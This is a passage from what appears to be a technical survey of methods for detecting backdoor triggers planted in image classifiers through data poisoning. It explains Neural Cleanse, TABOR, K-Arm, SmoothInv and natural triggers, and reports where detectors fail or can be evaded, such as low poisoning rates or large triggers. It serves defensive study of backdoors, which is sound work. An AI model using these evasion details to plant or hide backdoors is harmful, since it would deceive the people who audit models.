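The result also depends on which numbers the search adjusts. The simplest choice is the pixels themselves. Olah and colleagues instead described the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusted the strength of each wave. This is the Fourier parameterisation. If z is the list of strengths and A is the matrix that turns them into pixels, then x = Az, and a small step along the gradient in z changes the pixels in the direction

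A Aᵀ ∇f_c

instead of ∇f_c. When A gives broad waves more weight than fine ones, broad shapes grow faster and speckle grows more slowly. The search can still reach every picture it could reach before, and the best pictures are still the best. But there are usually many local peaks, pictures that no small change can improve, and the search may end at a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method mainly speeds up the search or also changes its destination.

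A pattern network restricts the picture more. It is a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, and the search adjusts its weights. Nearby coordinates usually get similar colours, so the shapes are smooth and clean. This suits a large, simple trigger such as a coloured star, but makes a few isolated pixels hard to produce.

### Why a planted trigger can appear

Data poisoning tends to make a trigger both consistent and strong. Speed-limit signs vary in angle, lighting and distance, while the yellow square looks much the same in every poisoned example. The square also has to outweigh the evidence that the picture shows a stop sign. In the first section's example, a stop sign gave logits of 5 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", so a trigger on that sign has to overcome a gap of 3. If it does so by raising the "speed limit" logit, it is among the most effective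 things the search could add to its image.

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows both this and how the search can fail. Its trigger pixels, t1 and t2, add to the target logit only when their sum exceeds 1.5. The logit is highest at (1, 1, 1, 1), where the natural pixels n1 and n2 contribute 2 and the trigger contributes 5, for a total of 7. The image that maximises it therefore shows both the natural pixels and the trigger.

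If the search starts from the clean image (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0), so n1 and n2 rise to 1 while t1 and t2 stay where they are. The search stops at (1, 1, 0.4, 0.3) with a logit of 2, and the trigger never appears. Adding the squared-pixel penalty moves the search further from the trigger, because it pulls t1 and t2 down to 0 and the logit does nothing to raise them. With λ = 0.25, the picture containing the trigger still has a much higher penalised value than the one without it (6 against 1.5), but the search cannot reach it from this start.

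Starting from a mid-grey image fails in the same way, because t1 + t2 is only 1. A random start can succeed. If t1 and t2 are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, their sum exceeds 1.5 with probability 1/8, and the gradient then raises both trigger pixels to 1. At least one of ten random starts succeeds with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, and it takes 23 starts to pass 95 per cent. The result of class visualisation can therefore depend on the starting image, even though the method is "input-agnostic" in the sense that it doesn't explain any particular image.

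If real detectors were this abrupt, a search from a random start would almost never find a larger trigger. Suppose a trigger has k pixels, and its detector switches on only when their sum is within 0.5 of the maximum. A random start then succeeds with probability 0.5ᵏ/k!, which is one in 384 for four pixels and about one in 186 million for nine. Since some methods recover triggers from random noise, at least some real networks must respond slightly to parts of a trigger or to rough versions of it, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

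### When ordinary features hide the trigger

Even when the search can reach the trigger, the picture it produces may show only ordinary features of the class. Suppose a regulariser allows only two of the four pixels to be bright. The two natural pixels would give a logit of 2 and the two trigger pixels would give 5, so the best picture shows only the trigger. If each natural pixel instead had a weight of 4, the natural pair would give 8, and the best picture would show only natural features. The trigger would still add 5 to the target logit of any image from another class, so it could be just as dangerous as before.

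Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, developed a form of class visualisation that later ran into this problem. Their method directly adjusts the pixels of a random image until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then raises one class's logit for 512 steps, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image. They wanted the finished image, or prototype, to activate the network in much the same way as real photographs do. To measure this, they ranked the activity in each layer and correlated it with the average for 100 real images of the class. In the network ResNet-18, prototypes scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.50 for single real images of the same class and 0.41 for images of other classes.

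They also used the prototypes to predict mistakes. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while the one for "mortarboard" had only a faint one. They guessed that adding a face to a picture of a mortarboard would raise the network's probability for "academic gown". On images they collected to test this, the network recognised 92.3 per cent of the mortarboards without a face and 70.5 per cent of those with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Nobody had planted this association, but an inspector would investigate a suspected trigger in the same way, by looking at the prototype, guessing which feature matters, and testing that guess on real images.

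The 2023 paper did not test the method on backdoors. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that did, in which entrants studied an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtler features, including triggers, behind the stronger natural features of the class, so they made two changes.

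The first was to replace the logit with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The competition report gives no formula, but for example, the cosine similarity between the logits (5, 2, 1) and the direction of the first class, (1, 0, 0), is 5/√30, or about 0.91. Doubling the logits to (10, 4, 2) doesn't change it. So the search gains nothing from scaling up all the logits together, which may leave more room for weaker features.

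The second change was to produce several pictures at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. Olah and colleagues had used such a diversity term earlier. For each picture, they recorded which pairs of filters in a layer responded in the same places, then penalised pictures with similar records. If one picture already shows the ordinary features of a class, the term favours different features in the others. Olah and colleagues caution that it can also introduce features unrelated to the class, such as stray eyes.

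These changes helped only in part. The organisers had kept four of the triggers secret, all of them everyday objects, and asked entrants to name them. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly named the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed a Christmas tree where the answer was a potted plant. The potted plant had the highest attack success rate of the four, at 40 per cent, compared with 18 to 32 per cent for the others. So a more effective trigger was not necessarily easier to see, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The entrants themselves say that natural features still tended to dominate their pictures. They expect that reliable use would need larger batches of pictures and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make the method hard to apply at scale. (A later section covers how well other people recognised triggers from such pictures.)

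Favouring prototypes that affect the network as natural images do may make a backdoor harder to find. Tagade and Rumbelow chose their random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the "goldfish" class and keeping the one whose prototype affected the network most like real goldfish. That combination rotates the image by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width, so a trigger that works only in one corner would rarely be in the right place during the search. Triggers can also activate neurons that ordinary images leave inactive, so settings that favour natural activity could filter them out.

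*ProDG* (2026) generates prototypes without data, directly from the weights of a trained network. It is meant to explain classifiers in fields such as healthcare, where privacy rules can make the training data unavailable.

### Cutting a pattern out of a canvas

Limiting the area that the pattern may cover can also stop ordinary features from crowding out a trigger. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* by cutting the pattern out of an existing picture, called the canvas. Their method needs some images from other classes, so it falls between pure class visualisation and a search for a trigger that works on many images.

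The method overlays part of the canvas x_c on an image x_n from another class:

x̃ = m · x_c + (1 − m) · x_n

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 shows the canvas and 0 shows the other image. Only the mask changes during the search. It starts at 0.5 everywhere and moves to reduce

−log P_y(x̃) + α × (average value of m)

where P_y is the probability of the class under study. The first term rewards a mask that turns images into that class, and the second keeps the mask small. After five passes through the images, the method keeps the pixels with the largest mask values, up to a fixed share of the picture. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating this with about five canvases and keeping the pattern with the lowest loss.

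Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They used Gu and colleagues' method to plant small triggers in networks, with "airplane" as the target class, then searched for patterns covering 1 per cent of the image, or about ten pixels. They compared the recovered patterns with the planted triggers by eye and found them similar. The match in shape and position was very close for a network trained on unaltered images, but training with random shifts, crops and flips changed both. They also saw trigger-like shapes where they had not planted a trigger, and suggest that the network may have learned similar patterns from ordinary data.

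To measure how well a pattern worked, they pasted it onto images from other classes and divided the share that the network then assigned to the pattern's class by its accuracy on real images of that class. In a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, the average over the ten classes was 0.03 for patterns covering 1 per cent of the image, 0.59 for 5 per cent and 0.88 for 10 per cent. Ordinary features evidently need more than ten pixels to be effective. In the backdoored networks, patterns covering 1 per cent were already highly effective, and almost no natural features of that size could match them.

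The contrast disappears at larger sizes because a network without a backdoor also has effective patterns. In an ImageNet network, a pattern for "chain" covering 10 per cent of the image scored 2.65. Since the network recognised only 26 per cent of real chain photographs, that score means it labelled about 69 per cent of unrelated images "chain" with the pattern added.

Zhao and colleagues also tested patterns from one network on another. Patterns from networks without a backdoor always worked on backdoored networks, but patterns from backdoored networks did not work on networks without one. This makes sense because a backdoored network also learns the ordinary features of its classes, while a normal network has never learned the trigger. If the inspector has a trusted network for the same task, a small pattern that works on the suspect network but not on the trusted one is therefore good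 evidence of something unusual.

The mask can only reveal colours that the canvas contains, so a white canvas can show the shape of a yellow square but not its colour. When the researchers let the search repaint the canvas as well, the ImageNet patterns no longer showed recognisable objects, and most of their pixels ended up in the four corners of the image. Zhao and colleagues left more complex triggers for later work.

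### Letting a program read the pictures

A person can't look through 1,000 class visualisations for every model, and may not know what to look for. Two methods use synthesised images to produce a score that a program can check.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (a different group from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*), built a detector that needs no data from the network's task. It starts from random images, which can be pure noise, and changes a small area of each one to excite the neurons in the layer just before the logits. The objective is

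max of Σ_i w_i r_i(x̂) − λ × (size of the changed area)

where x̂ is the changed image and r_i is the activity of neuron i. The weights w_i add up to 1, and the search adjusts them along with the image, so nobody has to guess which neurons belong to the backdoor. Nobody has to choose a class either. After the search, the detector calculates how much each class's logit rose on average. It reports a backdoor if the rise for some class exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target.

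In backdoored networks, the changes often showed the shape of the trigger, though sometimes in a different colour or place. In normal networks, they looked like random noise. The researchers measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 1,000 starting images per network, either photographs or noise, the AUC was at least 0.99. The test included only ten backdoored and ten normal networks.

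Detection also depended on how well the network had learned the backdoor. When the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training data, the attack worked on 99 per cent of images and the detector's AUC was 0.99. With 1 per cent poisoned, the attack worked on 82 per cent of images and the AUC was 0.94. With 0.5 per cent poisoned, the attack worked on only 30 per cent of images and the AUC fell to 0.70. An attacker who can accept frequent failures is therefore more likely to escape this detector.

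Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, trained a second network to read the pictures. For each class of a suspect model, they synthesised one image that maximises the logit and one that minimises it, using the squared-pixel and total variation penalties. The second network looks at the whole set and decides whether the model has a backdoor. Because 1,000 classes give 2,000 images, the researchers also tried replacing the set with summary statistics for each pixel position, such as the average and the median across images. They tested 200 models on each of three datasets, half of them with backdoors, and got these average AUCs:

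| What the second network reads | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that maximise a logit | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Images that minimise a logit | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics of both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The standard form of class visualisation synthesises an image that maximises a logit. On CIFAR-10, these images were barely better than guessing, while images that minimise a logit were very informative. The difference was small on Tiny ImageNet, and on ImageNet it was within the variation between training runs.

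Hussein and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to lower the score of a class other than the target may be to add the trigger. In a ten-class network, a universal trigger must make the network assign images from the nine other classes to the target class. If it lowers the logits of those nine classes, it can appear in nine of the ten minimising images. It can appear in only one of the ten maximising images, where it also has to compete with the target's ordinary features. On CIFAR-10, where the triggers were in the corners, the minimising images from a backdoored model had clear marks there. An inspector who looks at class visualisations by eye could make these images too, which would take one more search per class.

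This accuracy requires a large collection of example models. Hussein and colleagues trained the second network on 1,000 or 2,000 models, half of them with backdoors. In a separate experiment on Tiny ImageNet, 250 models worked nearly as well, but 100 could be too few. When the suspect model had a different architecture from the training examples, the AUC dropped to between about 0.8 and 0.9. The test triggers were also small patches like those in the training examples, so the results don't show how well the method would work on other kinds of trigger, such as a change of texture over the whole image.

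## Searching for a small pattern that works on many images

A class visualisation shows whatever raises a class's score most, so it may show the ordinary features of the class rather than a trigger. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the network assign many different images to one class, whether or not the changed images look like members of that class. For example, a pattern that makes a network classify a stop sign, a warning sign and a no-entry sign all as "speed limit" has to outweigh everything else in those images, and few patterns can do that with a handful of pixels.

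### What a limit on size achieves

The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections shows why the limit helps. Its target logit is

S = n1 + n2 + A · ReLU(t1 + t2 − 1.5)

where A is the strength of the backdoor, 10 in the original version. With no limit on brightness, the highest logit comes from turning on all four pixels, and the inspector has to guess which of them belong to the trigger.

Now suppose the four values can add up to at most 2. As in the previous section, the natural pair then gives a logit of 2 and the trigger pair gives 5, or 0.5A in general. Splitting the budget between the pairs is no better, because moving brightness from the natural pixels to the trigger pixels lowers the logit until the trigger pixels total 1.5, then raises it. The trigger pair gives the higher logit if 0.5A is more than 2, that is, if A is more than 4.

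A weaker backdoor would lose this comparison, but it might also be of little use to an attacker. Suppose all four pixels are dark on images of another class, and the target logit is 3 below the highest logit. The trigger can change the classification of those images to the target class only if A is more than 6, and any backdoor that strong also beats the natural pixels. If the target logit is only 1 below the highest, a backdoor with A = 3 works, but the natural pixels work better. The search would then return a natural trigger, which is the subject of the next section.

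### How Neural Cleanse searches

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method of Wang and colleagues, stamps the same pattern on every image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Zhao and colleagues later used the same formula to cut patterns out of a canvas, with a mask m that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. Neural Cleanse adjusts both the mask and the pattern's colours, Δ, so it can find a yellow square even if the starting pattern contains no yellow.

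For a class y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. As in the canvas method, the first term is −log of the probability that the network f gives to class y, known as the cross-entropy loss, and the second keeps the mask small. The mask size |m| is the sum of all the mask values. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a mask size of 16.

The search returns a large pattern that would work for almost any class if λ is too small, and a tiny pattern that doesn't work if λ is too large. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99 per cent of the images to class y. This makes the classes comparable, since each mask is roughly the smallest the search could find that meets this threshold.

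The method runs this search once for every class. If a planted trigger of 16 pixels works on all images, the smallest mask for the target class has at most about 16 pixels. The other classes have no such limit, because their masks have to imitate ordinary features. The target class should therefore have an unusually small mask if the attacker chose a small trigger.

### Deciding which mask is too small

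Suppose a network has ten classes and the searches return masks of size 20, 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110, 115 and 120. The median size is 103.5. The median distance of the ten sizes from 103.5 is 7.5, which is called the median absolute deviation. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to get 11.1. The multiplication makes the median absolute deviation match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

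The smallest mask is 83.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 83.5 / 11.1, or 7.5. As in NeuronInspect, the test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The next smallest mask, at 90, has an index of 1.2.

One extreme value barely changes a median, but the target would be much less conspicuous with the mean and standard deviation. Its mask of 20 lowers the mean to 96.5 and raises the standard deviation to 28.3, which would put it only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

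If the smallest mask were 85 instead of 20, the median and the median absolute deviation would not change, and the index would be 18.5 / 11.1, or 1.7. The network would pass the test because, with these other nine masks, the cut-off is about 81. This could happen even if the search had recovered the trigger perfectly, and the target class would still have the smallest mask of all ten. An inspector who also looks at the recovered patterns might still notice the trigger.

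### What Neural Cleanse recovered

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and on clean versions of them. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1 per cent of the image and sat in the bottom right corner. One of these four networks recognised digits, and the others recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the faces of 65 public figures, and the faces of 1,283 people in YouTube videos.

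The other two networks recognised the faces of 2,622 people and came from researchers who had developed a different attack, called Trojan Attack. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites particular neurons, then retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target class. One trigger was a square and the other looked like a watermark, and each covered 7 per cent of the image.

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the target class. It also flagged one innocent class in the network with the Trojan Attack square, and 23 in the YouTube network. A threshold of 2 is loose for a network with so many classes. If the pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of innocent classes, or 29 out of 1,282, would fall below the cut-off by chance. The sizes can't have followed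 that curve closely, though, since the test flagged no classes in the clean YouTube network.

The recovered masks were smaller than the planted triggers in every case:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| Public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
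| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern was in the right corner and looked roughly like the planted square, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it differed from the planted trigger in both position and appearance. Every recovered pattern still had an attack success rate above 97.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that an attack aimed at a few neurons leaves those neurons open to many patterns, and the search returns the smallest.

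This difference matters for repairing the network. In the network with the Trojan Attack square, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average activity of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered pattern and 17.1 with the planted trigger. The researchers used the recovered pattern to choose which neurons to remove. After they removed 30 per cent of one layer, the recovered pattern worked on only 10.1 per cent of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3 per cent. Testing the repair with the recovered pattern alone would have made the network seem nearly safe.

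Retraining worked better. The researchers stamped the recovered pattern on some clean images, kept the correct labels, and briefly trained the network on them. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 3.7 per cent. Retraining with a recovered pattern can therefore disable the trigger even when the two look nothing alike.

### Where the size comparison breaks down

Wang and colleagues also tested how large a trigger their method could detect. On traffic signs, the target class stopped standing out once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19 per cent of the image. The limit was 18 per cent on digits and 39 per cent on YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the size of the pattern needed to push every image into a class without a backdoor. That pattern is larger in a network with many classes, so a large trigger can still be small by comparison.

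The outlier test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes in the same network had their own trigger, because small masks were no longer unusual. The searches still recovered the right trigger for every infected class, so a person looking through the patterns could have found the backdoors.

When several triggers target the same class, one search can miss some of them because it returns only one pattern. The researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, and the first search found only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had success rates below 5 per cent.

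Other researchers had less success with Neural Cleanse on similar tasks. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in traffic-sign networks, triggered by white squares or Firefox logos of 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and raised a false alarm on the clean network. Huang and colleagues also found it unreliable on traffic signs when they compared it with their saliency method. Both groups were promoting a competing method, but their results suggest that Neural Cleanse's success depends on details of the trigger, the training or the search settings.

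### Steering the search away from the wrong patterns

To see what the search returns when it fails, Guo and colleagues ran it without any penalty on a clean traffic-sign network and a backdoored one, then sorted the incorrect patterns by eye. Some were very large or made of scattered specks. Some were compact but covered the sign itself, so they worked partly by hiding the evidence for the right class. Others covered the planted trigger but extended well beyond it.

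TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults:

- **Size.** The search pays for large mask values, and also for any colour in Δ outside the mask.
- **Scatter.** It pays for differences between neighbouring mask values, and the same for the colours outside the mask.
- **Blocking.** It pays ℓ(true class, f(x · (1 − m))). This is low only if the network still recognises the image after the masked area turns black.
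- **Excess.** It pays ℓ(y, f(m · Δ)), which is low only if the pattern alone, on a black background, is enough for class y.

The last penalty is based on saliency methods that look for the smallest part of an image that still produces the prediction. Here it can help find a trigger that is in none of the clean images, because the search has already added a candidate trigger to them.

The method also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score. The score adds the logarithms of the pattern's area and roughness, then subtracts the logarithms of three rates: how often the pattern sends images to class y, how often the network classifies images correctly when the masked area is black, and how often the pattern alone produces class y. A low score indicates a compact pattern that works without hiding the object.

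Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly told clean networks from backdoored ones in all the settings of their main experiment, although it usually flagged some innocent classes along with the target. They also measured how much of each planted trigger's area the search recovered. In networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 14 per cent. TABOR recovered 29 to 93 per cent of the black squares, but only 1 to 27 per cent of the Firefox logos. So detecting the backdoor did not mean recovering a pattern that a person could identify as a logo. (A later section covers how people did with TABOR's pictures.)

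Each penalty depends on an assumption about what attackers do. Guo and colleagues assume that triggers are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner, since a sticker over the middle of a sign would be easy to notice. The blocking penalty relies on this placement. If an attacker put a patch over the number on a speed-limit sign, blacking out the patch would also remove the number, and the penalty would steer the search away from the real trigger.

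TopoTrigger, developed by a team from SRI International in the TrojAI programme, uses a different penalty against scattered patterns. According to Reese and colleagues, it favours masks with few connected pieces. It relies on a mathematical tool called persistent homology, which works like water draining from a landscape. If mask values are heights, each peak appears as an island as the water falls, and the islands then join up. Peaks that stay separate for a long time count as distinct pieces. This penalty acts on the number of pieces, whereas a penalty on the differences between neighbours mainly discourages edges.

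TopoTrigger also runs the search several times and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones in shape and colour. This reduces the risk of settling on one convincing but wrong pattern. To choose between the candidates, the team trained a second network to assess their shape, colour, connectedness and effect on labels. Reese and colleagues report that both the connectedness penalty and the diversity reward improved detection. Accuracy rose by about 10 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of example models used to train the second network.

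### Choosing which class to search next

Running a search for every class takes a long time. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days for the largest face networks. If the trigger works on only one source class, the inspector has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 999,000 pairs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

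Wang and colleagues suggested pausing all the searches early, then finishing only the most promising ones. On the YouTube network, they kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks after about ten steps, which included the target class. This cut the time to 1.3 hours.

This shortcut can discard the target, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. In one TrojAI network with 14 classes, the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so the target didn't rank in the top five. Across the first four rounds of TrojAI, the shortcut averaged 58 per cent accuracy.

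They describe a similar weakness in ABS, a method that raises the activity of individual neurons on clean images to find those that push all the images into a single class. It then searches for patterns that activate the best candidates. In one backdoored network, the responsible neuron ranked 134th, but the method examined only the top ten.

K-Arm, the alternative by Shen and colleagues, treats the choice as a gambling problem. A gambler facing K slot machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can only find it by playing. Each machine, or arm, represents a search for one class or one pair of classes. A network with N classes has N arms for universal triggers and N(N − 1) for pairs, for a total of N², or 529 arms for 23 classes.

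The method first gives every arm two rounds, each trying to find a smaller pattern that still works. It then chooses one arm at a time, favouring arms whose masks are small and shrinking quickly. Suppose the masks for an innocent class measure 300, 120, 115 and 113 in successive rounds, while those for the target class measure 900, 700, 450 and 200. The innocent class looks better at first, but the method switches to the target class once the innocent class's mask almost stops shrinking. The choice is partly random, so an arm that starts badly can still be chosen later. When the method searches a pair, it also searches in the opposite direction, which helps to rule out natural triggers.

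Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on about 4,000 TrojAI models and report 31 per cent better accuracy than Neural Cleanse. Some of that gain may come from finishing on time, since one round allowed only 600 seconds per model. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. K-Arm still looks for the same kind of pattern, so its faster search is of little use if the trigger is too large or diffuse for a small mask.

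### Searching from a single image

All these methods need several clean images. A pattern that has to work on many images can't depend on the quirks of one, so it has to use something the network responds to generally. With one image, the search can usually find speckle that changes only that image's prediction.

SmoothInv gets around this by changing the network instead of the penalty. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, add random noise to N copies of the image and average the probabilities that the network F gives them:

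G(x) = (1/N) × Σ F(x + noise_i)

G is computed from 40 noisy copies of the image. The noise drowns out fine speckle, so the gradient of G points towards features that survive it. The search runs for 400 steps, adjusting a change p to the image x to minimise −log G_y(x + p) while keeping the overall length of p below a fixed limit. It uses no mask and no other penalty. In one version, a second network removes the noise from each copy before it goes to the classifier.

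Every class gets the same size limit, so mask size can't reveal the target class. To identify it, Sun and Kolter instead add the finished change p to other clean images. In all four networks they tested, only the change for the target class worked well on those images. The method therefore still requires a trigger to work on many images, but checks this after the search. Identifying the target class takes more than one image, although recovering the pattern takes only one.

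The four networks had very different triggers. The table shows the percentage of images that each recovered pattern sent to the target class, when each method had one image to search from and the researchers told it the target:

| Pattern | Polygon | Coloured square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100 | 54 | 99 | 80 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| TopoTrigger | 28 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
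| SmoothInv search without smoothing | 36 | 54 | 84 | 85 |
| SmoothInv without noise removal | 88 | 88 | 100 | 100 |

Smoothing clearly helped, especially with the polygon. For the two smallest triggers, however, even the unsmoothed search did well, so much of the gap there comes from dropping the mask. The comparison also puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it was designed for many images, and SmoothInv's figures use the best of several settings for each starting image.

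A pattern that works on many images may not resemble the planted trigger. For the coloured square, SmoothInv's pattern worked on 88 per cent of images, compared with 54 per cent for the trigger itself, but it consisted of small separate patches in colours found in the square, with no square visible. The network had only two classes, so some of the pattern's success may have come from ordinary features. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a concentrated green area on the object in the image, matching the planted trigger's colour and usual position.

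SmoothInv, like a saliency map, starts from one clean image and uses gradients. A saliency map explains the image as it is, but SmoothInv can reveal a trigger that is not in the image because it keeps changing the image. Once part of the trigger appears, the next gradient can make it grow. SmoothInv worked even when it started from entirely white or black images. For the nine-pixel trigger, the patterns it produced from these images worked on every test image.

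Smoothing also helps the search get started. In the earlier clean four-pixel image, the trigger pixels have a gradient of zero. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel, the sum of the trigger pixels passes 1.5 in about 13 per cent of copies. Averaged over the copies, the logit has a gradient of about 1.3 for each trigger pixel, compared with 1 for each natural pixel. The weaker noise in the SmoothGrad example almost never switched the detector on. Sun and Kolter used noise levels from 0.12 to 1.

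### Why gradient searches find planted triggers at all

Most of these methods find triggers without smoothing the network, even from starting points that contain no trigger. Real detectors must therefore be less strict than the one in the four-pixel model, as argued in the previous section.

According to Reese and colleagues, a TrojAI team at Indiana University observed that the output of a backdoored network often changes slowly around images that contain the trigger. The network therefore also responds to a wide range of slightly wrong versions of the trigger. This makes a search more likely to start at one of these versions or come across one, and the gradient can then lead it to a stronger version.

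The four-pixel model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the detector still adds 5 to the logit when both trigger pixels are fully on, but begins to respond earlier:

| Sum at which the detector switches on | Gradient once it is on | Chance that a random start switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 1 in 8 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 7 in 8 |

The trigger is equally powerful in all three versions. But the gentler the slope, the more starting points lead to it.

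Ordinary poisoning may make such gentle slopes more likely. The attacker stamps the trigger on many different pictures, and training often shifts, crops or rescales them, so the network has to recognise the trigger under varied conditions. A trigger meant to be used as a sticker on a real road sign also has to work in different light and at different distances.

Sun and Kolter tested how well a trigger tolerates noise and how much preventing this tolerance weakens the attack. The nine-pixel trigger succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on the original network and 94.9 per cent on a smoothed version with a noise level of 0.25. They then trained a new network to respond to the trigger but to give the correct class when noise covered the image. The attack's success rate fell to 59.6 per cent with smoothing and 92.6 per cent without it. SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked on 88.8 per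 cent of images on average. With the one-pixel trigger, the same training reduced the attack's own success rate from 79.7 to 45.8 per cent.

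## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary class feature

A trigger search can return an effective pattern from a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched clean networks that classify digits, traffic signs and celebrity faces. In each they found patterns that pushed images towards one class, with attack success rates of 81, 74 and 90 per cent. The yellow square that Gu and colleagues planted in their traffic-sign detector also had a success rate of 90 per cent. An inspector who finds a striking pattern with a high success rate therefore still has to work out whether someone planted it.

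### What makes a trigger natural

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean, downloaded ImageNet network. A 25 by 25 pixel patch in the corner of a picture, showing what look like a junco's eyes and beak, makes the network classify 78 per cent of hummingbirds as juncos. This is a natural trigger, a pattern that works like a backdoor trigger although nobody planted it. The beak is a real feature of juncos, and a network has to respond to such details to tell two kinds of small bird apart.

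A planted trigger differs from a natural one in that an attacker chose the association and arranged for the network to learn it. An adversarial patch is a pattern that someone designs after training to force an output from the network. Its designer may exploit a planted trigger, a natural one, or something that no person could name. A spurious signal, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray, becomes a natural trigger if the network relies on it heavily enough. A genuine feature, such as the junco's beak, can also become one.

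An ordinary class feature can act like a planted trigger. Suppose a company trains an animal classifier on unchecked photographs from the web, and one photographer's watermark appears on hundreds of horse pictures but on few others. The network learns to associate the watermark with horses, so pasting it onto a picture of a dog makes the network output "horse". A class visualisation might show the watermark as clearly as it would show a planted logo. Nobody attacked this network, but anyone who notices the association can exploit it. An attacker could also have created the same association by uploading the pictures deliberately.

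Liu and colleagues argue that a buyer should reject a network that someone has attacked, but could carefully use one with a natural trigger, since any network that separates similar classes may have one. They also report that planted backdoors are easier to remove than natural triggers, because a natural trigger may reflect a real similarity between two classes. *Isolate Trigger* reports less difficulty, as retraining cut the success rates of its natural triggers to below 0.3 per cent, though other patterns might still exploit the same weakness.

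### How often clean networks look backdoored

False alarms become more common as a scanner allows larger patterns. In TrojAI's Round 2, one clean network had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS, the neuron-based scanner from the previous section, found a patch resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor, as did Neural Cleanse. The organisers had planted polygons of 85 to 3,200 pixels in other networks, so a scanner had to allow large patterns to find them all. Liu and colleagues found that ABS, with a limit of 3,200 pixels, could raise false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

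To study false alarms, TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged, Reese and colleagues report. The list included 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and one or two models in each of the other three. Some of the nine rounds used text models, but Rounds 3 and 4 used image classifiers, and 11 and 6 of their 144 clean models were on the list, respectively.

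The evaluators treated these models as candidates for natural triggers and looked for what they had in common. In Round 4, the candidates tended to have had the strongest adversarial training, which adds small misleading changes to the training images. Yet Liu and colleagues say that IARPA introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS's false alarm rate did fall in that round. Adversarial training may remove some natural triggers while making other clean networks harder for detectors to judge. However, the evaluators did not find the same link in every round and did not establish its cause.

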